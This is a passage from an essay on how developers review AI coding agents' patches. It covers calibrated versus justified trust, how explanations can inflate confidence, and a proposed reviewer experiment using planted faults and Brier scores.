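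Some tools may help by directing developers' attention instead of giving them a statement to approve. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment in which 11 practitioners and students reviewed code using change impact analysis, which shows what other parts of a program a change affects. They worked quickly and found more bugs.

### Trust and warranted trust

A justification can make a developer trust a patch without giving her a good reason to. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, distinguish trust, a person's attitude, from trustworthiness, a property of what the person trusts. They criticize some research by employees of AI tool vendors for treating a high acceptance rate as a sign of trust. A developer who is short of time may accept code she doesn't trust. Even if she does trust it, the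 acceptance rate can't show whether the code is trustworthy.

Drawing on philosophy, Baltes and colleagues separate two requirements. Trust is well-grounded, or calibrated, if it matches how reliable the thing really is. It is justified if the person has good evidence for it. A developer can meet one requirement without the other:

| | Well-grounded | Not well-grounded |
|---|---|---|
| Justified | She tries [1,2,3,2,4] and other important cases, and the function is right. | She relies on a careful test report that somebody has forged. |
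| Not justified | She approves a correct function because it looks tidy. | She approves a wrong function because it looks tidy. |

Warranted trust requires both. Counting the correct patches developers accept would treat the two cases in the left column alike, although the developer who relied on tidiness will also approve the next wrong patch.

In the experiment with postconditions, programmers' judgements were badly calibrated, as their confidence had no significant relationship with whether they were right. This weakens any review process in which people approve what they feel sure about and ask a colleague about the rest, because they would often feel sure when they were wrong. The paper's title calls programmers overconfident, but the evidence for that is weaker, because a confidence rating of 4 out of 5 doesn't necessarily mean that they expected to be right 80% of the time.

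Explanations can make calibration worse. Baltes and colleagues report that explanations of AI systems don't consistently increase trust and often decrease it. A decrease is desirable if the explanation reveals a mistake. But people sometimes trust a system merely because it offers something that looks like an explanation. That would fit the higher confidence of participants who read under-specified comments.

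Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 software engineers for *Investigating and Designing for Trust in AI-powered Code Generation Tools* and found that coding tools also give developers little help in deciding how much to trust a suggestion. They note that delaying the AI's answer, so that people think about the problem first, has reduced excessive trust in other AI systems. A review tool could ask the developer what `remove_duplicates` should return for [1,2,3,2,4] before showing her the agent's test. This would stop her from simply agreeing with the agent, but she might give the wrong output, as people in the TiCoder study sometimes did when they had to supply outputs.

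### An experiment on real reviews

None of these experiments tested reviewers on changes to a system they maintain. *Code Review Comprehension* (2025), a study of ten experienced reviewers, reports the same limitation in earlier research, which often used small changes from unfamiliar systems without a real purpose. A developer who maintains the order log might see at once that a postcondition is wrong, even if she would miss the same mistake in an unfamiliar function.

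A better experiment would use real pull requests in projects that the reviewers know. The researchers would plant faults in some of the pull requests and randomly assign reviewers to groups. One group would see only the code and its description. Each of the other groups would also receive one kind of justification: examples of inputs and outputs, a postcondition, a postcondition with an explanation, or a report from an independent agent. The reviewers would know that the study included planted faults, and the researchers would keep the faulty changes out of the product.

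If a postcondition is right and complete, a faulty patch will fail it and never reach the reviewer, so the experiment has to include justifications that contain the same misreading as the code or are too weak to expose it. For a function that wrongly keeps one copy of each number, one reviewer might see the example that [1,2,3,2,4] gives [1,2,3,4], while another sees a postcondition that requires the same result. The researchers could then measure which form makes the mistake easier to notice.

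They would count the faults that reviewers caught, the sound changes that they wrongly rejected, and the time they spent, including the time to read the justification. To measure calibration, they would ask each reviewer for the probability that her verdict is right and calculate a Brier score:

```
score = average of (c − r)²
```

Here c is the probability a reviewer gives that her verdict is right, and r is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. A reviewer who is right 60% of the time but always claims 80% scores 0.28. She would do better by always claiming 50%, which scores 0.25.

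Suppose reviewers catch 40% of the faults from the code alone and 55% with a particular justification. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, researchers would need about 170 reviews of faulty changes in each group, and more if each reviewer handles several changes. If one change in five is faulty, they would need at least 850 reviews per group in total. Including a higher share of faulty changes would reduce that number, but reviewers who expect half the changes to be faulty would probably look harder than they normally do.

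If reviewers given a postcondition caught no more faults than those given only the code, the case for reading specifications instead of code would depend on the time saved. If reviewers caught more faults with examples, tools should turn each postcondition into a few well-chosen examples before asking anyone to approve it.
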